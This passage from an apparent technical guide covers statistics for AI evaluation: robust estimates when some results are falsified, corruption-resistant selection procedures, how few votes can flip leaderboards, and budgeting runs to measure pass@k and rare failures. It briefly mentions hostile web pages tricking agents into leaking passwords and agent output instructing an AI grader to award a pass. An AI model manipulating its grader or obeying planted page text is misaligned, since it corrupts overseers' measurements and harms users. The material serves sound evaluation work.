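The prescient adversary is no more dangerous than the oblivious one, because the worst attack on a median is to make every false value extremely high or extremely low, which takes no knowledge of the honest results. The malicious adversary can do up to about twice as much damage, because replacing a short run time with a long one removes an entry from one side of the median and adds one to the other.

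Errors can follow a pattern that looks malicious even when nobody intended harm. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 of the 28 faulty tasks were labeled "hard", so the errors were concentrated on tasks that agents were already likely to fail. A grader that misses one kind of failure also produces selective errors, because its results are wrong only where that failure occurs.

### Why medians are estimable and means are not

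Suppose honest run times range evenly from 0 to 60 minutes, and 20 of 1,000 recorded times are false. A single false entry of a million minutes raises the mean by 1,000 minutes. Because a false entry can be arbitrarily large, the error in the mean has no limit, however many runs the evaluator makes.

The median hardly moves. If all 20 false entries are very long, the middle of the list falls at about the 500th shortest of the 980 honest times, which is their 51st percentile. If all 20 are very short, it falls at the 49th. In general, an oblivious or prescient adversary can move the median only between the honest quantiles

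(1 − 2η) / (2(1 − η)) and 1 / (2(1 − η)).

In this example, the observed median is between 29.4 and 30.6 minutes instead of 30. A malicious adversary can move it as far as the 48th or 52nd percentile, at 28.8 or 31.2 minutes.

More runs reduce the sampling error but not this bias, which Altschuler and colleagues call U. The bias is small only if many honest results lie close to the median. If 50.5% of honest runs take one minute and the rest take ten hours, corrupting 2% of the results can move the median from one minute to ten hours.

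The *effective gap* between two configurations is the gap between their medians minus both biases. For agents with medians of 30 and 33 minutes and the same spread as above, it is about 1.8 minutes against an oblivious adversary and 0.6 against a malicious one. The number of runs needed to choose between them is inversely proportional to the square of the effective gap, so it is about 2.9 times as high as without contamination against the oblivious adversary and 25 times as high against the malicious one. If the effective gap is zero or negative, the adversary can make the two configurations indistinguishable, and no procedure can do better than guessing at random.

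Successive elimination still works with few changes when some results are corrupted. The evaluator compares medians instead of averages and does enough runs before eliminating any configurations. Some faster procedures can't be adapted this way, because they accept losing the best configuration as long as a nearly equal one survives. Contamination biases the comparison, so in each round the survivor can be worse than the lost configuration by as much as the bias without the evaluator noticing, and these losses add up over the rounds.

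### The limit for pass/fail scores

With pass/fail scores, a false result can shift the average of n runs by at most 1/n, so the mean is no longer at the mercy of one entry. But it still has a limit to its accuracy. Let h be the honest pass rate and m the pass rate that an evaluator would observe with unlimited runs. The honest results contribute (1 − η)h to m, and the false ones contribute between 0 and η:

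(1 − η)h ≤ m ≤ (1 − η)h + η.

Solving for h gives

(m − η) / (1 − η) ≤ h ≤ m / (1 − η).

For m = 0.75 and η = 0.02, the honest pass rate is between 74.5% and 76.5%, and more runs can't narrow that range. At 1,000 runs, Hoeffding's margin of 4.3 points is the larger source of uncertainty. At about 18,000 runs, the margin falls to one point, half the width of the range, and finding false results then improves the estimate more than adding runs.

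This calculation assumes that honest passes and failures are equally likely to be falsified, which is true for the oblivious and prescient adversaries. A malicious adversary can choose to falsify only failures or only passes, so h can be anywhere within η of m. The table shows both ranges for η = 0.02 and unlimited runs.

| Observed pass rate | Honest rate, oblivious or prescient adversary | Honest rate, malicious adversary |
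|---|---|---|
| 75% | 74.5% to 76.5% | 73% to 77% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% to 100% | 97.5% to 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 98% to 100% |

The difference matters most for rare failures. If 2% of results are false at random and the evaluator sees no failures, the failure rate among the accurate 98% is zero. If instead the grader fails to recognise a certain kind of harm, the system may cause that harm in 2% of runs and still get a perfect score.

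False results also limit how small a difference between two configurations the evaluator can detect. With η = 0.02 for each configuration and an oblivious adversary, an observed lead of more than 2 points proves that the leader is also ahead on honest results. An honest lead of up to 2.04 points can disappear or reverse, and only one above 4.1 points is certain to produce an observed lead of more than 2. Against a malicious adversary, the evaluator needs an observed lead of more than 4 points as proof, and only an honest lead above 8 points guarantees one.

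A broken task that gives every configuration a zero doesn't change their ranking, but leaked answers can, because they help only the models that have seen them.

### Medians and trimming on pass/fail scores

The median is a poor way to compare configurations on pass/fail data, because the median result is a pass whether a configuration passes 55% or 95% of the time. In *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, Mukherjee, Tajer and colleagues (2021) point out that the median method's assumptions exclude pass/fail scores, and they select by mean instead.

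Their estimator, the *trimmed mean*, sorts the results, drops a share α from each end and averages the rest. This can remove absurdly large run times. For pass/fail scores, it removes equal numbers of passes and failures, whether or not they are false, and the observed rate m becomes (m − α)/(1 − 2α). With α = 0.01, 75% becomes 75.5%. Trimming therefore can't correct the error from false results or reverse the order of two configurations, but it can erase rare failures. A pass rate of 99.5% becomes 100% because all the failures are in the bottom 1%.

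Mukherjee and colleagues give two procedures, the first of which is a version of successive elimination. The second keeps running either the leader or the rival whose confidence interval overlaps most with the leader's, and stops when no overlap remains. Both are meant to find the configuration with the highest honest mean, with probability at least 1 − ζ, against an oblivious adversary. That configuration's lead must exceed 2U, where U is on the order of ση√ln(1/η) and σ measures the spread of the scores. For pass/fail scores σ is at most 0.5, so with η = 0.02, 2U is at most about 4 points times an unspecified constant.

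No configuration can be eliminated before it has had 8·ln(1/ζ)/η² runs, which is about 60,000 for η = 0.02 and ζ = 0.05. This minimum rises as η falls, even though less contamination should make the problem easier, so it probably reflects the proof more than the difficulty of the problem.

The published trimming level, α = η/2, is also too low when scores have no upper limit. If 2% of run times are falsely recorded as a million minutes, dropping the top 1% leaves half of those entries in place, and the mean is still above 10,000 minutes. An evaluator has to trim somewhat more than η from each end to withstand such a one-sided attack.

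In tests on cartoon ratings and drug-screening data with 10% contamination, the overlap-based procedure needed the fewest runs, but only with confidence intervals narrower than the theory supports. With the intervals from the theory, successive elimination did better.

### An adversary with a total budget

*Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) limits the total amount of corruption instead of its probability. At each step, the adversary sees the score every configuration would get and may alter any of these scores before learning which configuration the evaluator will run. The largest change at each step, added up over all T steps, may not exceed a budget C. For pass/fail scores, C is the number of steps at which the adversary can flip results, so C/T plays much the same role as η.

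Under a fixed schedule, such an attack can succeed by changing only a few results. In the earlier example of sequential halving, with eight configurations and 2,400 runs, each configuration gets 100 runs before the first cut. An adversary who knows when the best configuration will run can change 20 of its passes into failures, which is fewer than 1% of all results. If that configuration was leading by 10 points, it now trails by 10 and will probably be eliminated.

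Probabilistic Sequential Shrinking removes the schedule:

1. Divide the evaluation budget into phases of equal length.
2. At each step, pick one of the surviving configurations at random and run it.
3. At the end of a phase, rank the survivors using only the results from that phase, and keep the best share 1/u of them.
4. Repeat until one configuration is left.

With u = 2, this is a randomised version of sequential halving. The first phase has 800 steps, and the evaluator runs the best configuration at about 100 of them. The adversary can't tell which 100, so to lower that configuration's average by 20 points, it has to alter the configuration's score at about 160 steps instead of the 20 it would need if it knew.

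With n configurations, the selected one is within

8C·⌈log_u n⌉ / T

of the best, except with a probability that falls exponentially as T grows. For eight configurations and u = 2, this comes to 24 times C/T. If the adversary can corrupt 1% of steps, the selected configuration may be up to 24 points worse than the best. To guarantee finding a configuration that leads by 10 points, C/T must be below about 0.4%, or ten steps in 2,400. The evaluator can run the procedure without knowing C but needs a limit on it to interpret the result.

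Setting u = 8 reduces the 24 points to 8. But that leaves only one phase, so the evaluator can't save evaluations by dropping weak configurations early. The corresponding bound for ordinary sequential halving is n times as large. In this example it would be 192 points, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The bound on the failure probability is very loose. With seven rivals 10 points behind, the bound only falls to 5% after about 3.4 million runs. The theory is more useful for showing how the damage grows with C and why random selection reduces it.

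Zhong and colleagues also prove that reliable selection is impossible when C/T is more than twice the lead. The adversary can then make the best configuration look as far behind the runner-up as it was ahead, and on some problems any procedure fails about half the time. At 1% corruption, this rules out reliable selection for leads below half a point. For eight configurations and u = 2, the guarantee applies only from 24 points, and neither result covers the leads in between.

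In simulations with 32 configurations and 2,000 runs, the randomised procedure found the best configuration more often than sequential halving or an even split. The attack was designed to exploit a fixed schedule, so the comparison favours randomisation. The protection also depends on hiding which configuration the evaluator has chosen. A compromised grader that can recognise a model from its answer can tell which configuration it is scoring and corrupt only the results of the one it is targeting.

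### How few votes can change a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, shows users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asks which is better. From these votes, the Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a score θ, such that A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top of the ranking. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the scores exactly.

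Removing two of 57,477 votes swapped the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In both votes, one of the previews had lost to a far weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th. A vote moves a model's score more when its outcome is less expected. If a model should win 95% of the time against some opponent, one loss lowers its score 19 times as much as one win raises it. A pass rate weights every result equally, so two results in 57,477 would change it by less than 0.004 percentage points.

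The result reflects the nearly equal scores of the top two models as much as it reflects the voting system. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more fragile when the gaps between scores are small. Other rankings were less fragile. Changing the top model took 28 of 29,845 votes in an arena for image tasks and 61 of 24,469 in one for search. In MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. MT-bench's ranking may be less fragile because of the expert judges and better questions, or because it compared only six models.

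Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tried adding votes and reversing them. On the same Chatbot Arena data, reversing three votes changed the top model. They then counted a challenger as overtaking only if the two models' confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took 13 times as many changes on average across the data sets, but 12 reversed votes were still enough for one position in the middle of the Chatbot Arena ranking. An ordinary confidence interval accounts for chance variation between honest votes, but not for someone who picks the most influential votes to change.

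When Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely changed. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of all votes with random labels moved two models by up to five places. For these leaderboards, then, whether someone can choose which votes to falsify matters much more than how many votes are false.

Deliberate manipulation is also feasible. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) raised models' ranks in simulations on public arena data by planting votes, prompts and model entries.

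An operator can respond by reporting close contests as ties and inspecting the most influential votes before publishing. Deleting those votes just because they are unusual would be a mistake, because a strong model sometimes gives a worse answer than a weak one, and users who vote for the weak model in those cases are voting honestly.

### False results and real failures

An adversary can tamper with the measurement or with the test case. Suppose an agent does 1,000 tasks, and the log records a password leak in ten of them. Those ten entries should not count if someone forged them, but if hostile web pages tricked the agent into leaking the password, the entries are correct and may be the most important result of the evaluation.

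The scores are identical in both situations. With a harm score of 100 for a leak and 0 otherwise, the mean is 1, while the median and the mean after trimming 1% from each end are both 0. An estimate of 0 is correct for the forged log, but it leaves out the real harm from the hostile pages. No formula that uses only the scores can distinguish the two situations, so the evaluator has to look at other evidence, such as the transcript, the final state of the sandbox, a second grader's verdict or a repeat of the run.

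| What happened | Is the recorded result true? | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct solution | No | Correct the grade |
| Someone cast fake votes | No | Remove them if identified; otherwise allow for them in η |
| The model had seen the answer | The pass is real, but is not evidence of ability | Leave it out of the ability estimate |
| A hostile page made the agent leak data | Yes | Keep it as a failure |
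| A hostile page kept the agent busy until the cap | Yes, as a lower bound on cost | Keep it as a censored run and check what the agent did |
| Text in the agent's output told an AI grader to award a pass | No | Regrade the run, and record the manipulation as behaviour of the agent if the agent wrote the text |

Even confirmed failures on hostile cases can make an average failure rate misleading. Suppose someone plants ten hostile pages among 1,000 tasks, and the model fails on those ten and no others. The 1% failure rate then depends on how many pages were planted and doesn't show how often users will meet such pages. The evaluator can report the hostile cases separately, as ten failures in ten attempts, and use other data to estimate how common they are in real use.

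## Should hard cases get more of the budget or less?

Even if every recorded result is true, the evaluator must still decide how many runs to give each case. Suppose a benchmark has two cases, and the evaluator has 1,000 runs to divide between them. A configuration solves one case on half of its runs and the other on one run in a thousand. The best split depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the table, p is the chance that a single run succeeds.

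| Goal | Runs proportional to | Case with p = 0.5 | Case with p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate average score | √(p(1 − p)) | 941 | 59 |
| The smallest possible worst error on any case | p(1 − p) | 996 | 4 |
| The same relative error on every case | (1 − p)/p | 1 | 999 |
| The average chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries | √(p(1 − p)^1,999) | 0 | 1,000 |

### Average scores

If a case with true pass rate p gets b runs, its observed pass rate has a variance of p(1 − p)/b. For a fixed total budget, the benchmark average is most accurate when b is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single run. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published this rule for surveys in 1934. The standard deviation is 0.5 for the coin-flip case and 0.032 for the hard case, so the coin-flip case gets about 16 times as many runs.

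All 59 runs on the hard case will probably fail, so the evaluator will record a pass rate of zero instead of 0.1%. That barely affects the average. A case that the configuration solves 99.9% of the time would also get 59 runs, because its results are just as predictable.

The number of runs Neyman's rule saves depends on the mix of cases. If half the cases have a success rate of 50% and the other half 0.1%, the rule needs 44% fewer runs than an even split for the same precision. If the rates are 50% and 20%, it needs only about 1% fewer.

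Hard cases often use more of the budget per run as well. If a run uses c units of budget, the best number of runs is proportional to √(p(1 − p)/c). A ten-hour task uses 600 times as much budget per run as a one-minute task, so at the same success rate p, the longer task should get about a 24th as many runs.

The evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate it during the evaluation. If a case's first two runs both fail, the estimate is zero, and the formula assigns the case no more runs. Any practical version therefore needs a minimum number of runs per case or a cautious estimate of the variance.

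### The worst error on any case

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes a method for AI graders that includes a cautious estimate of this kind. A language model that grades answers may give the same answer a different score each time, so evaluators query it repeatedly and average the scores. Saha and colleagues aim to minimise the largest error on any answer. That error is smallest when every average has the same variance, so the number of queries for each answer should be proportional to the variance of a single score, σ², rather than to its standard deviation.

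Suppose the scores for one answer have a standard deviation of 1, those for another have a standard deviation of 3, and there are 100 queries to divide between them. Neyman's rule splits the queries 25 to 75. The rule that minimizes the worst error splits them 10 to 90, which gives both averages a standard error of 0.32. With an even split, the noisier average would have a standard error of 0.42. For the mean over both answers, however, the 10-to-90 split gives the same standard error as the even split, so an allocation that is optimal for one goal can offer no gain for another.

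Saha and colleagues' algorithm, ROBIN-HOOD, first queries every answer a few times. It then repeatedly queries the answer for which an upper confidence bound on the variance, divided by the number of queries so far, is largest. An answer whose first few scores happened to agree therefore still gets more queries. On HelpSteer2, a data set of rated chatbot answers, ROBIN-HOOD reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternative with about half as many queries.

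On pass/fail cases, the same goal leaves the hard case with four of the 1,000 runs. Its recorded rate will almost certainly be zero, which is off by only 0.1 percentage points. But four runs are too few to distinguish a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs from one that occurs once in a hundred thousand. That distinction depends on relative error, so the hard case now needs more runs than the easy one. A relative standard error of 10% takes 100 runs at p = 0.5 and 99,900 at p = 0.001.

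### At least one success in k tries

Users can retry a failed request, and attackers can keep resending a harmful one. The usual measure for this situation is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, which for one case is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, derive the best allocation for estimating the benchmark's average pass@k. A small error in p changes pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times that error. Squaring this factor and multiplying by the variance p(1 − p)/b gives k²p(1 − p)^(2k−1)/b. The total is smallest when b is proportional to

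√( p(1 − p)^(2k−1) ).

With k = 1 this is Neyman's rule. The next table compares the resulting weights with those for k = 1,000.

| Success rate p | Weight for k = 1 | Weight for k = 1,000 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.000004 | 99.996% |
| 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.0116 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.0090 | 9.5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.1% |

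For k = 1,000, the coin-flip case needs no precise measurement, because its pass@1,000 is practically 100% whether p is 0.4 or 0.6. The runs should go to cases that might or might not yield a success within k tries, so the case with p = 0.001 gets essentially the whole budget. The weight peaks at p = 1/(2k), or 0.0005, then falls as cases get harder, reaching zero for an impossible case.

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows every p, and it relies on a large-sample approximation. At p = 0.001, a thousand runs produce no successes 37% of the time, and the direct estimate of pass@1,000 is then 0%, although the true value is 63%.

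### Predicting pass@k from a small budget

The standard unbiased estimate of pass@k needs at least k runs on every case. To predict pass@1,000 from far fewer runs, some researchers have plotted pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales and extended a straight line through the points. Kazdan and colleagues found that these lines often predicted pass rates above 100%. One reason is that the regression treats the points as independent, but they all come from the same runs.

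They model the spread of difficulty across cases instead:

1. Assume that the cases' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β.
2. For a case with success rate p and b runs, treat the number of successes as binomial.
3. Choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
4. Average 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution.

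Pass@1,000 depends heavily on the shape of the distribution near zero, which an evaluator cannot infer from the average score alone. With α = 1 and β = 10, the average success rate is 9.1% and pass@1,000 is 99%. With α = 0.1 and β = 1, the average is again 9.1%, but pass@1,000 is only 52% because many more cases are nearly impossible.

Kazdan and colleagues therefore concentrate on the hardest cases. At each step, they run the case with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the case with the fewest attempts, then at random if any are still tied. Each case thus keeps getting runs until its first success, then gets no more until every other case has also had a success.

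One synthetic benchmark, "Hard Outlier", was designed to suit this rule. One case has a success rate of 0.0001 and the rest are between 0.1 and 0.3. With 100 cases and 2,000 runs, for example, an even split would give the outlier 20 runs. Under the rule, the other 99 cases need about 5.5 runs each to get a success, which leaves roughly 1,450 for the outlier. Predictions improved on this benchmark, but even 1,450 runs have only a 14% chance of producing a success on the outlier, and one case in 100 can change the benchmark's pass@1,000 by at most one point.

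In another synthetic test, half of the cases had a success rate of 0.3 and half were impossible, so the true pass@1,000 was 50%. Splitting the budget evenly gave estimates that were too high, because a few failures were not enough to tell whether a case was impossible or just hard. The adaptive rule gave the correct estimate with a much smaller budget.

A third test separates the effect of the sampling rule from that of the beta-binomial fit. It had 64 cases with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 256 runs. The table gives the root-mean-square error in pass@1,000, in percentage points.

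| | Even split | Hardest case first |
|---|---|---|
| Older way of fitting a beta distribution | 17.4 | 5.1 |
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The beta-binomial fit reduced the error far more than the new sampling rule did. With that fit, the confidence intervals for the two sampling rules overlap. The test also favours the beta-binomial fit, because the test's success rates are evenly spread and a uniform distribution is a beta distribution.

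Kazdan and colleagues tested their method on real data, using 10,000 recorded attempts on each of 100 to 200 problems from three benchmarks. Two cover mathematics and programming. The third, AdvBench, contains harmful requests, so a success there means that an attack worked. Their full method made the most accurate predictions across models and benchmarks. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives', which makes its typical error about a third as large. However, this comparison changes both the fit and the sampling rule, and they acknowledge that the benefit of the sampling rule alone is difficult to isolate on these datasets. If most cases are hard, the rule spreads its runs almost evenly anyway.

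The argument that the predictions converge also depends on every case having a success rate above zero. A task whose grader rejects every solution never records a success, so it takes every remaining run once all the other cases have succeeded. The audit of Terminal-Bench 3 found 14 tasks on which even the author's own solution failed, and such tasks would share the rest of the budget. Anyone using this rule should first check that each task has a solution that passes, then limit the runs per case. The limit can be based on the smallest success rate that matters. For example, ruling out a rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes 2,995 failures in a row.

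### Counting the cases that pass reliably

Some evaluators want to know how many prompts a system handles reliably, for example by passing on more than 90% of runs. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, start with a prior belief about each prompt's pass rate and update it after every run. They compute the probability that each prompt's pass rate is above the threshold, and give the next run to the prompt they expect to most reduce the uncertainty in the total count.

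Suppose three prompts have had ten runs each, and the prior on each pass rate is uniform. One passed all ten times, one passed five times and one never passed. The probability that the pass rate is above 90% is 69% for the first prompt and under 0.1% for the other two, so the next run goes to the first. The prompt that passed five times would get the most runs under Neyman's rule, but it needs no more here because it is clearly below the 90% threshold.

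Kher and colleagues compared their method with an even split of the budget on four benchmarks, drawing repeatedly from recorded runs. Their method reached the same accuracy with 43–44% fewer runs on two agent benchmarks, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) and GAIA (web research), and with over 50% fewer on MT-Bench, where they compared two models' answers. The agent tests were small, with 15 tasks from ALFWorld and 27 questions from GAIA.

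On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful prompts, a pass means that the model refuses. With a threshold of 95%, the adaptive method saved none of the budget. The model refused nearly all the prompts more than 95% of the time, but confirming this takes many trials. With a uniform prior, it takes 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that the refusal rate is above 95%, but only 13 to be equally sure that it is above 80%. At thresholds of 80% or lower, the method saved 54–84% of the budget.

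The count can still leave out how serious the worst failure is. Kher and colleagues also ran each prompt an equal number of times to estimate the lowest refusal rate for any prompt. They found a 90% probability that the model refused at least one harmful prompt less than 2% of the time. Their adaptive rule would not allocate runs to finding this minimum, because once a prompt is clearly below the threshold, the count is the same whether its refusal rate is 60% or 1%.

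### Stopping once the estimate is precise

An evaluator can also work through the benchmark and stop wherever the estimate is good enough, rather than choosing where each run goes. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. After each batch of runs, optstop computes a 97% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 97% probability if the statistical model is right. By default, it stops when the interval is less than 5 percentage points wide. It can stop repeating an individual case, or stop testing a whole group of cases once the group's average is precise enough.

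Pilditch tested it on nine combinations of three score types (pass/fail, ratings and continuous scores) and three performance levels. Each full test had about 200 cases, each run ten times. The software completed all the runs and recorded when it would have stopped, so the early and full results come from the same data. Stopping early would have removed 57% to 97% of the runs and changed the mean score by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. Continuous scores gave the largest savings because each one carries more information than a pass or a failure.

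In the setting with the largest saving, optstop would have stopped after 54 runs, leaving at least 146 of the 200 cases untested. Pilditch emphasises that every case stays eligible for testing, which is true until testing stops for the group. An evaluator can estimate the average precisely without running every case, but one who is worried about a few unusual cases needs to run them all.

The package has a safeguard for rare successes. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, it multiplies the interval's width by five before deciding whether to stop, so the actual interval must be narrower than one percentage point. The safeguard was never triggered in the nine settings because the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data in which 0.65% of runs succeeded. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, about four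 times the true rate. With it, optstop stopped after 910 runs with an estimate of 0.8%.

For this simulation, however, Pilditch set the safeguard to activate below 10% rather than the default 1%. The premature estimate of 2.7% is above the default, so if the package compares the two, the safeguard would stay off and the test could still end at 120 runs. An evaluator who expects rare events should raise the threshold.

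The safeguard also applies only to rare successes. Pilditch reasons that these matter when testing whether a model has a capability, while rare failures matter less when measuring something it can clearly do. But many safety tests record a refusal as a pass, so a model that refuses 99.5% of harmful requests gets a high score, and optstop's safeguard does not cover the other 0.5%. The evaluator can fix this by recording the harmful outcome as the success.

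In simulations of pass/fail scores, the nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The model also keeps each case's success rate between 0.25% and 99.75% for numerical stability. A case with a true rate of 0.01% should have a pass@1,000 of 9.5%, but the lower limit gives about 92%, so these estimates are unsuitable for predicting results over many tries.

### Correcting for uneven sampling

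Uneven allocation makes the overall pass rate misleading. Under Neyman's rule, the two cases in the opening example get 941 and 59 runs. The average of their true pass rates is 25%, but the pass rate over all 1,000 runs will be about 47% because most of the runs go to the easier case.

Computing a pass rate for each case and then averaging those rates fixes this if the number of runs per case doesn't depend on the results. If each case is run until its first success, the pass rates are too high, because the runs always stop right after a success. A case with a true rate of 30% will average 52%. In the synthetic benchmark with half its cases impossible, the measured average would be 26% instead of 15%. Kazdan and colleagues avoid this error by fitting the counts with a likelihood, which doesn't depend on how past results influenced the choice of cases, but their answer then depends on how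 well the beta distribution fits.

A more general fix is to choose cases at random with known probabilities and weight each result by the inverse of its selection probability. Suppose a benchmark has 900 ordinary cases and 100 hard ones, and each hard case is five times as likely to be selected as an ordinary one. On each draw, an ordinary case has a 1/1,400 chance of selection and a hard case 5/1,400. If a configuration solves 80% of the ordinary cases and 10% of the hard ones, its true score is 73%, but its expected unweighted score is only 55%. In an even draw, every case would have a 1/1,000 chance. Dividing that by the actual probabilities gives weights of 1.4 for ordinary cases and 0.28 for hard ones, which bring the expected score back to 73%. The evaluator can therefore sample hard cases more often and still report an unbiased average.

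*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) combines this weighting with predictions. Its method, FAQ (Factorized Active Querying), uses past results from other models to predict the probability p that a new model will answer each question correctly. The chance of selecting a question depends on the predicted standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), and, early in the test, on how much the answer would improve the other predictions. FAQ also spreads a small part of the selection probability, 5% by default, evenly across all questions so that it can still select any of them.

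For a benchmark of N questions, each draw gives the estimate

average prediction over all questions + (z − p̂)/(Nq),

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, p̂ is the prediction for the selected question and q is its selection probability. FAQ averages these estimates over all draws. If it expected a 90% chance of success on a question that it was half as likely to select as under an even draw, a wrong answer contributes a correction of −1.8. The expected result equals the true score even if the predictions are poor. Better predictions only make it more precise.

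Wu and colleagues tested FAQ on about 2,200 newer models, using results from 2,200 older ones as the history. With a complete history, FAQ was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions, and its 95% intervals covered the true score close to 95% of the time. When it had no history for the benchmark and used predictions transferred from a different one, that multiple was at most 1.32. The coverage guarantee holds only for large samples. A standard finite-sample bound would give a uselessly wide margin of 157 percentage points at 1,200 questions.

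FAQ saves budget by asking fewer questions whose answers seem predictable. An even draw of 1,200 from 12,000 questions would include any particular question about 10% of the time. Under FAQ, a question that the model seems certain to answer correctly may have a chance as low as 0.5%. This hardly affects the accuracy of an average but makes an unexpected failure much harder to find.

Weighting also requires random selection. The rule that always runs the hardest case chooses at random only to break ties, so at each step any easier case has a selection probability of zero, which no weight can correct for.

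### Cases that look unsolvable

Someone who uses a model to solve problems may want to stop trying the hopeless ones. In *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, Zuo and Zhu (2025) consider a user who wants to answer as many questions correctly as possible with a fixed number of attempts. Their method removes a question once an answer scores well enough, and moves the remaining attempts to questions that still seem solvable. One version favours questions on which the model gives varied answers. Gains over an even split reached 11 percentage points on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

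This rule makes sense for producing answers, since attempts at an impossible question are wasted, but it gives an evaluator poor measurements of both solved and unsolved cases. Runs on a solved case stop at the first success, so its estimated pass rate is too high. Cases with no success get few runs, so their success rates remain uncertain, and these cases matter most for pass@k.

A few failures are weak evidence that a case is unsolvable. In a single run on ALFWorld by Kher and colleagues, the agent failed four of the 15 tasks, but it later solved two of those four on at least 10 of 15 attempts. In tests of harmful requests, an "unsolvable" case is one on which every attack so far has failed. Suppose the evaluator gives up after 20 failed attacks. If the true success rate were 1%, all 20 attacks would fail 82% of the time, but an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of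 succeeding at least once. The 20 failures show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 14%, so the evaluator should report that limit instead of zero.

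## How can rare, severe failures be measured on a limited budget?

The 14% limit after 20 failed attacks comes from a formula that works for any event an evaluator has looked for and not seen. If each run has a chance p of a severe failure, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that n clean runs leave plausible at 95% confidence. For more than a few dozen runs, it is very close to

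3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 clean runs the failure rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. At $1.84 a run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, that would cost about $55,000 for one configuration. A system that passed could still fail up to 100 times a day if it handled a million requests a day. If one of the runs fails, the limit rises to 4.7/n, and the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

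The formula assumes that the runs are independent and use the same mix of prompts that users will send. Repeat runs cannot replace new prompts either. If the 30,000 runs are 100 prompts run 300 times each, the system could still fail every time on up to 3% of users' prompts.

Repeated testing also makes a passing result weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer builds ten versions of a system, all with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and releases whichever completes 30,000 runs without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so there is a 40% chance that at least one does.

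### Why a race on average score misses the failure

Suppose configuration A solves 72% of tasks but deletes the user's files once in 1,000 runs, while configuration B solves 70% and never deletes anything. If each is run 300 times, there is a 74% chance that A deletes nothing. If it does delete files in one run, that counts as one unsolved task and lowers A's average by a third of a percentage point, so A is still likely to score higher than B.

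A heavier penalty doesn't fix this. If one deletion cancels out 100 solved tasks, A's true score falls to 62%, and B is better by 8 points. But a race of 300 runs won't show a gap of that size. A leads by about 2 points with no deletion and trails by about 31 with one deletion (22% of races), so the evaluator correctly picks B only if a deletion occurs.

Comparing the number of deletions directly takes far more runs. If both configurations had the same failure rate, each failure would be equally likely to come from either one, and the chance that three failures all came from A would be one in eight. With five failures, that chance falls below 5%. An evaluator needs about 8,000 runs of each configuration for a 90% chance of seeing that many.

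### Measures of the tail

An evaluator can replace the average with a measure that depends on the worst results. Three are common:

- The *worst-group score* is the average score in whichever group of cases has the worst average.
- A *quantile* is a level that a given share of runs does not exceed. If the 99% quantile of harm is 10, at least 99% of runs have a harm score of 10 or less. In finance this is the *value at risk*.
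- *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean of the worst share α of runs.

For example, suppose a wasted hour has a harm score of 10, deleted files score 100, and everything else scores 0. In 1,000 runs, configuration C wastes an hour 100 times, spread evenly across task types. Configuration D deletes files five times, always on one of the 50 tasks that involve strangers' web pages.

| Measure of harm | C: 100 minor faults | D: 5 severe faults | Preferred |
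|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.5 | D |
| Mean in the worst group | 1.0 | 10 | C |
| 99% quantile | 10 | 0 | D |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 10 | 5 | D |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 50 | C |

The 99% quantile misses D's deletions because they make up only 0.5% of runs. CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of runs, includes them, but the comparison depends on α. When α is above 5%, the average includes so many harmless runs that D looks better.

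The guarantees that discard a share δ of the hardest cases leave out the part of the tail that CVaR measures, if they and CVaR rank the runs by the same quantity.

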